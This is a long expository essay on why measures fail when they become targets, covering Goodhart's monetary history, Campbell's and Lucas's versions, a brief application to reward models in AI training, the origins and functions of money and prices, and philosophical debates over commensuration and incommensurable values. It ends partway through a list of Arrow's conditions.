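# Shared standards of value, and why measures fail when they become targets

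## What does it mean that a measure fails when it becomes a target?

Large groups of people coordinate using shared standards of value such as money, prices, grades and scores. These give strangers a common way to compare things, and each stands in for something harder to state. Governments, firms and schools therefore often attach rewards to such numbers, which then sometimes stop tracking what they stood for. The best-known statement of this problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. The American psychologist Donald Campbell and the American economist Robert Lucas published related claims in 1976. Writers have since applied the idea to education, medicine, management and, more recently, the training of AI systems.

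### The terms, with a school test as the example

Parents want a school's pupils to learn. That is the goal, written G. Nobody can observe learning directly, so the school sets a test and records the score. The score is a measure (or "metric"), written M, which is a quantity that someone records to indicate how far the school meets its goal. People who judge the school by the score because they cannot see the learning are using it as a proxy, a measure used in place of a goal that they cannot observe or state directly. If the education ministry then ties the school's budget to the score, the score becomes a target, which is a measure with rewards, penalties or selection attached.

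The discrepancy is the difference between measure and goal, M − G. Both must be on the same scale, so suppose that an examiner with unlimited time would rate a pupil's real command of the syllabus at 60 points out of 100. The pupil scores 63 on the test, so the discrepancy is 3. Lucky questions and bad mornings produce small discrepancies in both directions, which largely cancel out over a whole school. Now suppose that the budget comes to depend on the score, and the teacher spends six weeks on past papers. The pupil's score rises by 12 points to 75, but real command rises by only 1 point to 61, so the discrepancy grows to 14. The ministry has no such examiner, so it sees only the score.

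Optimisation pressure is how strongly people or machines select or change options to raise the measure. A teacher who glances at last year's test paper applies a little, while a school that rebuilds its timetable around the test and dismisses teachers whose classes score badly applies a lot.

People usually trust a measure because it correlates with what they want to know about, meaning that the two tend to move together across a set of cases. For example, schools where pupils know more have higher test scores on average. Statisticians express the strength of a correlation as a number from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the cases lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means that there is no straight-line tendency. A correlation describes the cases collected, under the conditions at the time. It does not show what will happen if someone raises one of the two quantities. Last year's scores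 tracked learning because teachers taught the syllabus and the test sampled it, but if teachers change what they do, the same test will sample something else.

"The measure fails" can mean several things. If every school gains ten points by drilling its pupils on past papers, the scores overstate learning everywhere, but they still correlate with learning as strongly as before and rank schools just as well. If some schools drill hard and others refuse, the ranking becomes misleading too. If drilling crowds out teaching, pupils learn less, and that loss would remain even if the ministry threw the scores away. Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas were not all worried about the same kind of failure.

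### The money equations that stopped working

Goodhart worked for many years at the Bank of England, and his claim came out of the Bank's trouble with a particular set of equations. In the years around 1970 the Bank's economists estimated how much money people and firms choose to hold. Graham Hacche set out the standard form in 1974: Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, related money holdings to real income, prices and the interest rate that people could earn on other assets. In words:

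log(money held) = constant + a × log(real income) + b × log(prices) + c × log(interest rate)

People do not adjust at once, so the equation also included the previous quarter's holdings. For the broad measure of money, M3, the estimates implied that people made a little under 85 per cent of any desired change within a year. (The M in M3 stands for money, and has nothing to do with the M for measure above. M3 takes in interest-bearing deposits; the narrow measure, M1, leaves out time deposits, the kind that a customer cannot withdraw on demand.)

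A stable equation of this kind is useful to a central bank. If holdings of money depend in a fixed way on income, prices and interest rates, the bank can treat growth in the money stock as a sign of growth in spending, and can work out what interest rate would produce the money growth it wants. In 1972 another of the Bank's economists, L. D. D. Price, judged the equations accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

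In September 1971 the Bank changed the system that the equations described. Under a reform called Competition and Credit Control, it dropped its ceilings on bank lending, and the big high-street banks gave up their agreement on interest rates. To test the equations, Hacche fitted them to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. A sound equation should miss by more than twice its standard error, the typical size of its errors, in about one quarter out of twenty. The M3 equation missed by that much in eight of the ten quarters, and each time the true figure was higher than the prediction. For companies' holdings, the error in one quarter of 1973 was over 11 per cent. The M1 equation had only two significant misses.

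Hacche traced the trouble to the reform. Before 1971, the interest banks paid on deposits had made no detectable difference to how much money people held, so the equations left it out. After the reform, the big banks began to bid against one another for large deposits, which made money in the bank an attractive investment. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 per cent and M3 by about 75 per cent. Some of the growth came from companies with good credit, which could at times borrow from their banks at one rate and deposit the money back in the banking system at a higher one. Each round of this added to M3 without anybody producing or buying anything. Hacche doubted that it mattered much in the long run, but it made the quarterly figures jump.

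He had some further support for his diagnosis. Canada had passed a similar reform in 1967, and its money figures then moved in a similar way. When he refitted the old M3 equation with data up to the end of 1972, it implied, absurdly, that money holdings would never settle at any level. The equation became plausible again when he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, which are large deposits that investors can trade, but he still advised caution about relying on it.

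Goodhart took this experience to a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney in 1975. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the Sydney paper, Goodhart (1984) called the attempt to run the new system troublesome and at times unhappy. He proposed that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a later first-person account that survives as an unsigned blog repost, appears to be an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart himself. It describes the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart also said that he is better known for a throwaway line in a speech than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

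According to the entry, central banks in several countries had targeted whichever measure of money had the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975, that relation had broken down most severely for the measures they had picked. This is more informative than a general breakdown would be, because the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could have upset the relation for any measure.

The British case fits this account only loosely. West Germany began to publish monetary targets in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975. *The 1981 Budget*, a historical study, records that the British Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced a target for M3 in July 1976, the year after the Sydney conference. The Bank had given the money figures more weight as indicators since 1971, but no bank or company stood to gain from a high M3 figure itself. The companies that borrowed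 in order to deposit wanted the interest. The British regularity broke down because the rules people had been operating under changed. "Pressure for control purposes" can cover such a change if read broadly, but the case is quite different from that of a school that drills for a test.

### Campbell and the corruption of the process

Campbell studied how to find out whether social programmes do any good. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that, at least in the United States, the more a society uses a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt the indicator and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these pessimistic laws, and they are now known together as Campbell's law.

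Campbell compared two sets of figures from Chicago to show that what matters is how a measure is used. People trusted the census but suspected the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently.

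Campbell's clearest example comes from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where private contractors taught schoolchildren who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's achievement test score rose, and they taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. This is gaming, which means raising a measure in ways that do not serve its goal. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was by definition a higher score on that one test or, in the notation above, that M was G. Most people found the affair scandalous, though Campbell noted that educators still disagreed about a milder practice, coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests. He also passed on rumours of subtler tricks. One was to give the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that the later gain would look large. Another was to teach only the pupils who had scored lowest,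 since some of them had just had a bad day and would do better the second time without any teaching.

Campbell wrote that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators of what a school achieves when teachers aim at general competence. Once the scores become the goal of the teaching, they lose that value and also distort the education. The point about distortion is Campbell's addition to the idea, and a case he took from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick illustrates it better than Texarkana does. Police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve, had reason to favour prisoners who confessed to old burglaries. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by admitting to more unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of the admissions were false. The pressure therefore distorted sentencing as well as the clearance rate.

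Campbell took this evidence seriously but described it as mostly anecdotal. Later work on schools draws on more evidence. For example, ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* reports that gains on high-stakes tests do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes tests.

### Lucas and expectations

Economists used equations fitted to past data to forecast the effects of a new policy. Lucas's objection, known as the Lucas critique, was that the numbers in those equations reflect decisions people made under the old policy. People who understand the new policy will decide differently, so the old numbers will give the wrong forecast.

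Inflation and unemployment make a simple case. Suppose that a firm hires more workers when prices rise faster than it expected, because it takes the higher price of its own product for a sign of stronger demand. With invented figures:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years people expect inflation of 2 per cent. In a year when it reaches 4 per cent, unemployment is 5 per cent; in a year when it stays at 2, unemployment is 6. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment sees a dependable trade-off, in which two extra points of inflation reduce unemployment by one point. The government decides to hold inflation at 6 per cent for good, expecting unemployment of 4. In the first year it may get it. But firms and workers soon come to expect 6 per cent, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and unemployment returns to 6 with inflation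 three times as high as before. The trade-off disappears because people learn what the policy is and take it into account, not because anyone cheats or falsifies a statistic.

According to the entry on Goodhart's law, the law includes the core of Lucas's point but is somewhat broader, because it also covers the people who set the target. Authorities that have announced a target want to report success, so they may change their own conduct or ignore someone manipulating the figures.

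Applying all the claims to the school test shows how they differ. Suppose a ministry notices that pupils with high mathematics scores at sixteen tend to earn more at thirty, and starts to pay schools for mathematics scores. If Goodhart's claim holds, the link between scores and later earnings should weaken. If Campbell's holds, mathematics lessons should also get worse. Lucas's claim concerns the ministry's forecast. If the ministry announces that university places will depend on the mathematics paper, and predicts the results from past years, the prediction will be wrong because families will plan around the new rule. Pupils could learn more mathematics than anyone forecast, so the failure Lucas described is compatible with a better school, unlike the damage Campbell had in mind.

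### How the popular wording arose, and who was first

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. According to the glossary entry Parker, *Goodhart's Law*, it appears on page 308 of Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, which is about the spread of audit in British universities. She was rewording Hoskin (1996), *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, a chapter on the history of holding people to account by numbers, which gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's example was the upper second, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps anyone tell students apart. This can happen without any student cheating, and the students may all have learned a good deal.

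The rewording changed Goodhart's claim. He described a regularity between two quantities, which anyone with data on both can check, while Strathern's sentence mentions only one measure and doesn't specify what it was good for. It also omits Goodhart's "tend to", so a tendency with exceptions now reads like a rule without any. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that people may have stretched the term "Goodhart's law" until it became ambiguous, and they distinguish four ways a metric can fail.

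There is also a dispute over who stated the idea first. Jeffery Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that the credit belongs to Campbell. Versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Even without the earliest ones, the dates support Rodamar, since Campbell presented a version of his 1976 paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Manheim and Garrabrant say only that Campbell "arguably" has precedence. Their caution seems right, because Campbell was the first to make the claim that most people now mean when they cite Goodhart, but the narrower point about statistical regularities and monetary control is Goodhart's.

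### The same terms in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. Over many thousands of rounds, the system takes actions, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the points. For a task such as answering questions helpfully, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward, so developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a second system, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its output as the reward for the first. They use a reward model because it can score far more answers than people could read. In the terms of the school test, the goal is what people actually want from the system, and the measure is the reward. The reward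 is a target from the first round because the training procedure is designed to raise it.

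## Why do large groups need a shared standard of value?

Attaching rewards to a number tends to make it a less reliable measure, but large groups cannot manage without such numbers. A family can, because its members know one another, remember who did what, and can argue about what is fair. In a city of a million people, most of those who depend on one another will never meet. They need a shared standard of value, a scale that members of a group accept for comparing unlike things because others accept it too.

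### Aristotle's builder and shoemaker

Aristotle, in book V, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, asked how a builder and a shoemaker can trade fairly. People trade because they do different work, so a doctor trades with a farmer rather than with another doctor. Their products are so unlike that they must first settle how much of one equals how much of the other. Aristotle concluded that society requires exchange, exchange requires equality, and equality requires a common measure, which money supplies. If a house is worth five minae (a Greek unit of money) and a bed is worth one, a house is worth five beds.

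In Aristotle's view, people's need for one another's work makes goods comparable. Money is a conventional proxy for that need, and he linked its Greek name, *nomisma*, to *nomos*, the word for law. He granted that things so different cannot, strictly speaking, share a measure, but he thought need provided a standard accurate enough for practical purposes. Critics of commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on a common scale, doubt that such a standard is always accurate enough.

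The argument goes too far in implying that every exchange needs a common measure. In a single swap, each side only has to prefer what it gets to what it gives up, and Aristotle himself noted that before money people must have traded beds for houses directly. The case for a common measure is much stronger when there are many goods and many traders.

### A hundred goods and 4,950 ratios

The English economist William Stanley Jevons put a number on this in 1875. Jevons, in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange*, pointed out that a price list under barter would have to quote every good in terms of every other. With 100 goods, each has 99 possible partners, and counting them all this way counts each pair twice:

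100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 exchange ratios

If traders choose one of 100 goods, say silver, as the unit, they need only 99 prices, one for each of the other goods. Anyone can work out the remaining 4,851 ratios by division. With 1,000 goods, traders need 999 prices instead of 499,500 ratios.

The ratios must also be consistent with one another. Suppose a sheep trades for 6 sacks of corn, a sack of corn for 2 cheeses, and a sheep for 10 cheeses. A trader can buy a sheep with 10 cheeses, swap it for 6 sacks of corn, and swap the corn for 12 cheeses, gaining 2 cheeses. When everyone quotes prices in silver, the ratios between goods are automatically consistent.

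This is the use of money as a unit of account, the unit in which people state prices and debts. Money is also a medium of exchange, something people accept in order to pass it on, which solves a different problem. Without a medium of exchange, a hunter with spare meat who wants arrows must find someone with spare arrows who wants meat. People can use money as a unit of account without using it as a medium of exchange. Jevons told of a Paris singer who gave a concert in the Society Islands and received a third of the takings, which included three pigs, twenty-three turkeys and five thousand coconuts. She could value her fee at about four thousand francs, but she could not spend it because there was so little coin on the islands, and she had to feed the fruit to the pigs. In England, by contrast, merchants settled most of their payments without coin by setting off purchases against sales recorded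 in the same unit.

The arithmetic makes prices look more exact than they are. The Austrian economist Carl Menger denied that a given quantity of one good is simply equal in value to a given quantity of another. He observed in *On the Origins of Money* that someone who buys a book and tries to resell it in the same market will get less for it. The loss is slight for corn and severe for astronomical instruments. The unit's value also varies. Jevons explained that a standard of value is only a substance people choose for expressing ratios, and that there is no reason to think its value stays the same for even two days.

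### Why a standard holds

In an 1892 paper, Menger set out to explain why people hand over useful goods for metal discs they have no use for. His answer starts with the fact that some goods are easier to sell than others. A man who brings a telescope to market and wants shoes may never meet a shoemaker who wants a telescope, but he may well meet someone who offers silver for it. Since many people want silver for ornaments, taking it brings him closer to the shoes, even if nobody yet thinks of silver as money. Other traders notice that he does well and copy him. Each new person who accepts silver makes it easier to spend, which gives the next person a better reason to accept it, until people take silver purely to pass it on.

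Once most traders accept a standard, it is hard to dislodge. Suppose nine traders in ten take silver and one takes copper. A newcomer who would find copper more convenient will still use silver, because only one trader in ten would accept copper. Even if all ten would prefer copper, none gains by switching alone. Wide acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a standard is good.

Goodhart (1998), in *The two concepts of money*, remarked on how high inflation has to be before the public abandons a currency for a foreign one such as the dollar. Once people switch, they do not readily switch back.

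### Did trade or the state create money?

Menger thought that money grew out of trade, without any agreement or law. He argued that if rulers or assemblies had founded it in so many places, some record of such an important event should survive, and he knew of none. He accepted that states later improved money by minting reliable coins and fixing legal standards.

Goodhart defended the rival view that the state was usually central. Part of his argument is that an ordinary person can judge a cow or a sack of salt, but not the purity of a lump of gold, so raw gold makes poor money until someone stamps it with a guarantee. Governments did this in the great majority of cases. A mint full of bullion needs protection from robbers, and a private minter is always tempted to put less gold in the coins. A ruler who expects to pass on the throne has more reason to resist that temptation, although plenty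 of rulers gave in.

Taxes are another reason. Colonial governments repeatedly demanded taxes in money to push subsistence farmers into producing for sale. In the American Civil War, the Confederate treasury secretary expected people to accept government notes if taxes were payable in them, because every taxpayer would need some. This fits Menger's point about acceptance, because a tax office is a very large trader that has promised to take the currency, which gives everyone else a reason to take it too.

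The historical evidence is harder to interpret. Goodhart argued that if money were purely a product of trade, a society that had it would have no reason to go back to barter, yet most trade in western Europe returned to barter after Roman government collapsed. Uneasy Money's *Where Does Money Come From?* (2012), an economics blog post written in reply, argues instead that people had less need for coins because long-distance trade had collapsed and local economies had become self-sufficient. Government and trade declined together, so it is hard to tell from the Roman case which explanation is right. Goodhart's other example is Japan, where the government stopped minting coins in 958. According to one history he quotes, the economy had returned to barter by the end of the century, but according to another, rice and cloth then served as the medium of exchange. If the second account is right,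 the Japanese had lost their coins but still had a kind of money, as Menger would have expected.

Goodhart also pointed out that countries and currencies match almost one to one, whereas a theory based on the convenience of traders would predict currency areas that cross borders. The euro has since broken the pattern, though governments created it by treaty. The match is good evidence that states keep control of money once they have it, but little evidence of how money began. His best evidence about origins is that people in some societies used money to pay bride-price and compensation for killings and injuries before they used it in markets. Goodhart still called the order of events contentious, though he reported that Jacques Melitz, an economist on Menger's side of the dispute, accepts that such payments came before money's general use in trade.

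Scholars disagree about how Aristotle thought money originated. Goodhart, citing the *Politics*, counted him as a supporter of the market account, while Menger listed him among those who traced money to convention or law. In *Aristotle on justice in exchange*, Peacock agrees with Menger, at least about the *Ethics*, because he takes Aristotle to mean that people set up currency by a deliberate act.

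Money can arise without a state. Goodhart himself mentioned the cigarettes that prisoners of war used as currency, and probably also the cocoa beans of the Aztecs. But states have founded or run most of the currencies that historians know well. On why groups need a standard, the two accounts differ less than they appear to, because each describes a way of getting enough people to accept something that the rest will follow.

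### What a price of tin can carry

In 1945, economists were debating whether a central authority could plan a whole economy. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that such an authority would lack the knowledge it needed. Much of that knowledge is about particular times and places, for example that a ship is about to sail half empty, a machine is idle, or a surplus could cover a shortage. The people on the spot have this knowledge, but statistics leave it out because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

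People in a large group know their own circumstances but not everyone else's. Hayek argued that prices convey the information they need about others' circumstances, and used tin as his example. If a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin then use less of it because it costs more, without needing to know which of the two happened.

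In an invented example, tin costs £100 a tonne. A cannery could replace each tonne with glass for £120, while a solder-maker would have to pay £180 for a substitute. When a mine closes and the price of tin rises to £130, the cannery switches to glass and the solder-maker keeps using tin. The remaining tin goes to the firm that would find it harder to replace, though nobody has asked either firm about its costs. The glassworks gets more orders and needs more sand and fuel, so the change also affects people who have never thought about tin. Hayek compared prices to a telecommunications system. He claimed only that tens of thousands of strangers would move in the right direction, not that they would adjust perfectly.

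Prices also discourage firms from exaggerating their needs. If a planner asked firms how badly they needed tin, each would have a reason to exaggerate, whereas in a market a firm has to pay for the tin it claims to need.

### When prices mislead

That safeguard works only if the buyer bears the full cost. When tin was at £100, the cannery used it because glass cost £120. If smelting each tonne also polluted a river and cost the fishermen downstream £40, the full cost of the tin would be £140, and glass would have been cheaper for everyone combined, assuming that making it did no similar harm. The price leaves out the fishermen's loss because they are not party to the sale. A tax of £40 a tonne would correct the price, but somebody would first have to measure the damage, and the smelter would have good reason to dispute the figure.

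Prices also mislead when they cannot change. If the government had capped tin at £100 when the mine closed, the cannery would have had no reason to switch to glass. Hayek acknowledged that the system works less well as prices become more rigid, although he expected other terms of the contract to adjust to some extent, perhaps through slower delivery. Menger noted another case, in which owners hold back part of the supply. The price then rises as if the good were scarce, and users economise on something plentiful.

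A price also gives more weight to people with more money. Menger listed both buyers' purchasing power and the strength of their want among the things that decide how easily a good sells. A poor family that badly needs a medicine may affect its price less than a rich family that only wants some in the cupboard. If the goal is to get medicine to the sickest people, the price is a bad measure of how well a country is doing.

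### Bushels and baskets

A price means little unless buyer and seller agree on the quantity, and in early modern Europe they often could not. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott drew on the historian Witold Kula's *Measures and Men* to describe how local units of grain varied with the way people filled the container. He cites a seventeenth-century calculation from Kula that put a French *boisseau* of wheat at 172,000 grains when levelled off and 220,160 when heaped, or 28 per cent more. A landlord entitled to ten *boisseaux* could therefore raise the rent by more than a quarter, without changing the number in the lease, by insisting on heaped ones.

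Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review* quotes Scott on disputes besides levelling, including how damp the grain could be, whether anyone could shake the container, and whether to pour from the waist or the shoulder. Pouring from the shoulder packed the grain tighter. Some towns therefore kept a metal copy of their measure with a trusted official or carved it into the stone of a church. Paris set an iron *toise*, a unit of length of about two metres, in a wall of the Grand Châtelet. A buyer could use a public copy to check a seller's measure without trusting the seller.

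A town's own measure is of limited use to people elsewhere. In passages that Eliason quotes in his reading notes on the book, Scott wrote that central monitoring was impossible without fixed units, and that French officials thought a national market required uniform measures. The officials also had their own reasons for wanting uniform measures. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), describes how little pre-modern states knew about the people, property and harvests under their rule, partly because every district had its own measures. A uniform bushel made tenants easier to tax, though it also protected them from landlords who heaped the grain.

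A technically good standard is not always adopted. At a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Measurement in the Social Sciences* (2011), George Bohrnstedt said that political and commercial interests worked against the metric system in the United States, despite support from scientists in many countries. The same is true of standards in research. Robert Hauser told the workshop that sociologists have three main rival scales of social class, and that this rivalry leaves fewer comparable studies.

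### Numbers for people who do not trust one another

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. He was disputing the usual explanation, that officials are imitating the natural sciences. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, illustrated his argument with income tax. A government could ask citizens to pay their fair share, but many would claim special hardships. It could let wise officials decide what each person owes, but their decisions would differ from place to place, and people would soon suspect favouritism. So it writes detailed rules, and adds more as accountants look for loopholes.

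His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. For years the Corps got on well with members of Congress who wanted projects in their districts. A 1936 act then required it to show that the benefits of any flood-control project exceeded the costs. Power companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, began attacking its figures in public. They asked how it had forecast freight traffic and what interest rates it had assumed. The companies stopped few projects, but the Corps had to spell out its methods.

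A figure alone was not enough to settle an argument. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam. A presidential directive said the choice of agency should depend on the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits, but the two agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than ten years. Afterwards the government moved towards a single method for all agencies. These histories show that people can't use a number to hold an official to account if the official chooses how to calculate it. They also show how distrust can lead to common rules, but they cover only a few American institutions, so they don't show how often it does.

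In *the greatest number*, a Triple Canopy interview, Porter said that applying rules strictly enforces a kind of equality, since nobody gets special treatment. But he also wrote that legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading, and that in the 1920s and 1930s, American accountants who wanted to add their own judgement to the figures largely lost to regulators who wanted uniform ones.

### Comparing, coordinating and holding to account

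According to research on standards and valuation reviewed in Krüger's *Theoretical Contributions to a Sociology of (E)valuation*, standards make things comparable, coordinate people and win trust for decisions. Each function places different requirements on a standard such as the bushel. A farmer comparing the yields of two fields can use any basket, as long as he fills it the same way each time. Merchants placing orders with one another need to use the same bushel, but it hardly matters whether it is heaped or level. A tenant who wants to hold a landlord to account needs a bushel that the landlord cannot alter and the tenant can check.

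A measure can therefore do one job well and another badly. Hauser rated the unemployment rate the most successful of the public statistics he discussed. Everyone refers to the same figure, and its definition is public. But it leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it understates hardship most when unemployment is high and is unreliable for comparing a slump with a boom. Hauser ranked the levels that American schools use to report pupils' achievement lower. Experts had judged them badly founded, but he thought public and political demand for simple measures of accountability had outweighed the criticism. A government that needs a number to hold schools to account may keep using one that compares them poorly.

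## What is lost when unlike things are put on one scale?

Prices and bushels both depend on commensuration, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens define as comparing different things by a common metric. This is harder when people care about several qualities of each thing, as they do with hospitals. To rank hospitals, someone has to choose which qualities count, measure and weight each one, add up the weighted scores and discard everything except the total.

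### Two hospitals, two rankings

Suppose that a health ministry chooses survival and comfort, and scores each out of 100. Hospital A gets 90 for survival and 60 for comfort. Hospital B gets 80 and 75. The ministry thinks survival matters more, so it gives survival a weight of 0.7 and comfort 0.3:

A: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81

B: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 75 = 78.5

With equal weights, A gets 75 and B gets 77.5, so B leads instead. The hospitals tie at 78 when survival has a weight of 0.6, which makes one point of survival worth one and a half points of comfort. A is the better hospital only if a point of survival is worth more than that, and the ministry cannot find out whether it is by collecting more data on the two hospitals.

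The effect of equal weights depends on how the scores are scaled, so equal weights aren't neutral. Suppose the ministry rescales each measure so that the worst hospital in the country gets 0 and the best gets 100. If survival scores run from 70 to 95 and comfort scores from 50 to 100, A now has 80 for survival and 20 for comfort, while B has 40 and 50. With equal weights, A leads by 50 to 45, although neither the patients' experience nor the weights have changed.

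The Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines health, education and income, gives its three parts equal weight. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, calls such weighting transparent but "essentially arbitrary". It also reviews the alternatives. Statisticians can derive weights from patterns in the data, but that only hides the value judgement. Experts or the public can set the weights, but the result then depends on who takes part and how the organisers word the question. Researchers can also estimate how much of one good people would trade for another, for instance by measuring how strongly health and income are each associated with life satisfaction. This last method does derive weights from data, but someone still has to decide that reported satisfaction is the right standard.

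Once the ministry publishes only the total, a hospital with 81 for both qualities looks the same as hospital A. A patient who needs a minor operation that almost everyone survives might sensibly choose the more comfortable hospital, but can't tell from the total which that is. A total also lets a gain in one quality make up for any loss in another. The expert group wanted separate indicators for environmental limits because, in measures of national wealth, new buildings and machines can mask the destruction of forests and soil.

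### Careers that no number can rank

So far the difficulty has been to find the right weights. Some philosophers think that for certain choices there are none to find. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the reasoning, known as the small-improvement argument. Applied to the two careers, it runs:

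1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the original two careers are not equally good either. If they were, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one, and step 3 denies that.

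Raz called such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. The argument is a problem for any ranking by totals, because two totals are either equal or one is higher. When hospitals A and B tie at 78, one extra point for comfort raises A to 78.4 and puts it ahead. If the hospitals are like Raz's careers, one point should not be enough to make A better, and new weights would only change where ties occur.

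The first and third steps rest on intuition, which critics have explained in other ways. Perhaps one career is better and we know too little to tell which. Or perhaps "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not help. In the same way, one of the three ordinary relations would hold between the careers, but it would be indeterminate which. An advantage of this explanation is that everyone already accepts that vagueness exists. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the ministry. If reasonable people would give survival any weight from 0.5 to 0.7, the ministry has no good reason to rank A against B. It can still rank a hospital with 92 for survival and 80 for comfort above both, because that hospital has the highest weighted score whatever the weights.

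Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, objected to the comparison itself. She thought that valuing something means taking a certain attitude to it, and that different goods call for different attitudes. She imagined someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. That person would ordinarily ask what they owe their mother and their friend, not which of the two is worth more overall. Anderson argued that where comparing overall worth has no practical use, a statement that one good is better is neither true nor false.

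Raz made a related point about an offer of a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month, which most people would find insulting. He argued that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of that kind of companionship. If he is right, someone who sets a rate between the two has already changed the companionship they are trying to value. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, since he did not think that people who take the money act against reason.

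Ruth Chang replied that people do sometimes need the comparisons Anderson thought pointless, as when a museum can afford only one of two paintings. She also has a different account of Raz's careers. In *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002), she argued that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every way two things can compare, and that there is a fourth relation, being "on a par".

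Chang's example is creativity in Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Her argument uses a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a clearly bad one. Mozart is more creative than the bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang thought one small step along the row could not turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the row, including Michelangelo. Critics dispute this assumption, which resembles the reasoning that removing one hair at a time never makes a man bald.

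If Chang is right, people can choose rationally between such options, but a single number still misdescribes them. Without that number, though, a series of reasonable-looking choices can leave someone worse off. A clarinettist might switch to a legal career that is on a par with music, then to a slightly worse musical career that is on a par with the law, and then pay to get her first career back. She ends up with the career she started with and less money. The trader who turned 10 cheeses into 12 by way of a sheep exploited the same kind of gap, which a common unit closes. Chang answers that when people choose between options on a par, they can commit to one, which gives them a reason not to switch back.

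### What a budget implies about a life

Economists point out that anyone with a limited budget trades such goods against one another anyway. Suppose a transport ministry refuses to spend £10 million on road barriers that would prevent four deaths, and in the same year spends £10 million on railway signals that prevent one. The ministry may have refused on principle to put a figure on human life, but its decisions imply two contradictory figures, less than £2.5 million per death prevented on the roads and at least £10 million on the railways. If nothing else is at stake, moving the money from the signals to the barriers would save three more lives.

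Officials can make such decisions consistent by using the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, so it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die, and it does not determine when a rescue team should stop digging for a trapped miner.

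This is a strong argument for stating the rate openly when public money is involved, since people can then dispute it, but a weaker argument that the rate measures what a life is worth. A budget shows what officials chose, and they may have chosen carelessly. Raz could also accept all of the arithmetic, because choosing law over music does not show that law is the better career. Poor people can pay less than rich people to avoid the same risk, so a ministry that used each group's own figure would build its barriers in rich districts. Using one average for everybody would avoid this, but whether to do so is a moral decision that cannot be settled by surveying what people pay.

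### Why rankings do not add up

The ministry might prefer to leave the weights to the public, by asking people to rank the hospitals and then combining their rankings. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and at least two people, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people hand in.
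- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, the result does too.
- Whether the result puts A above B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put C.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two options always decides the result.

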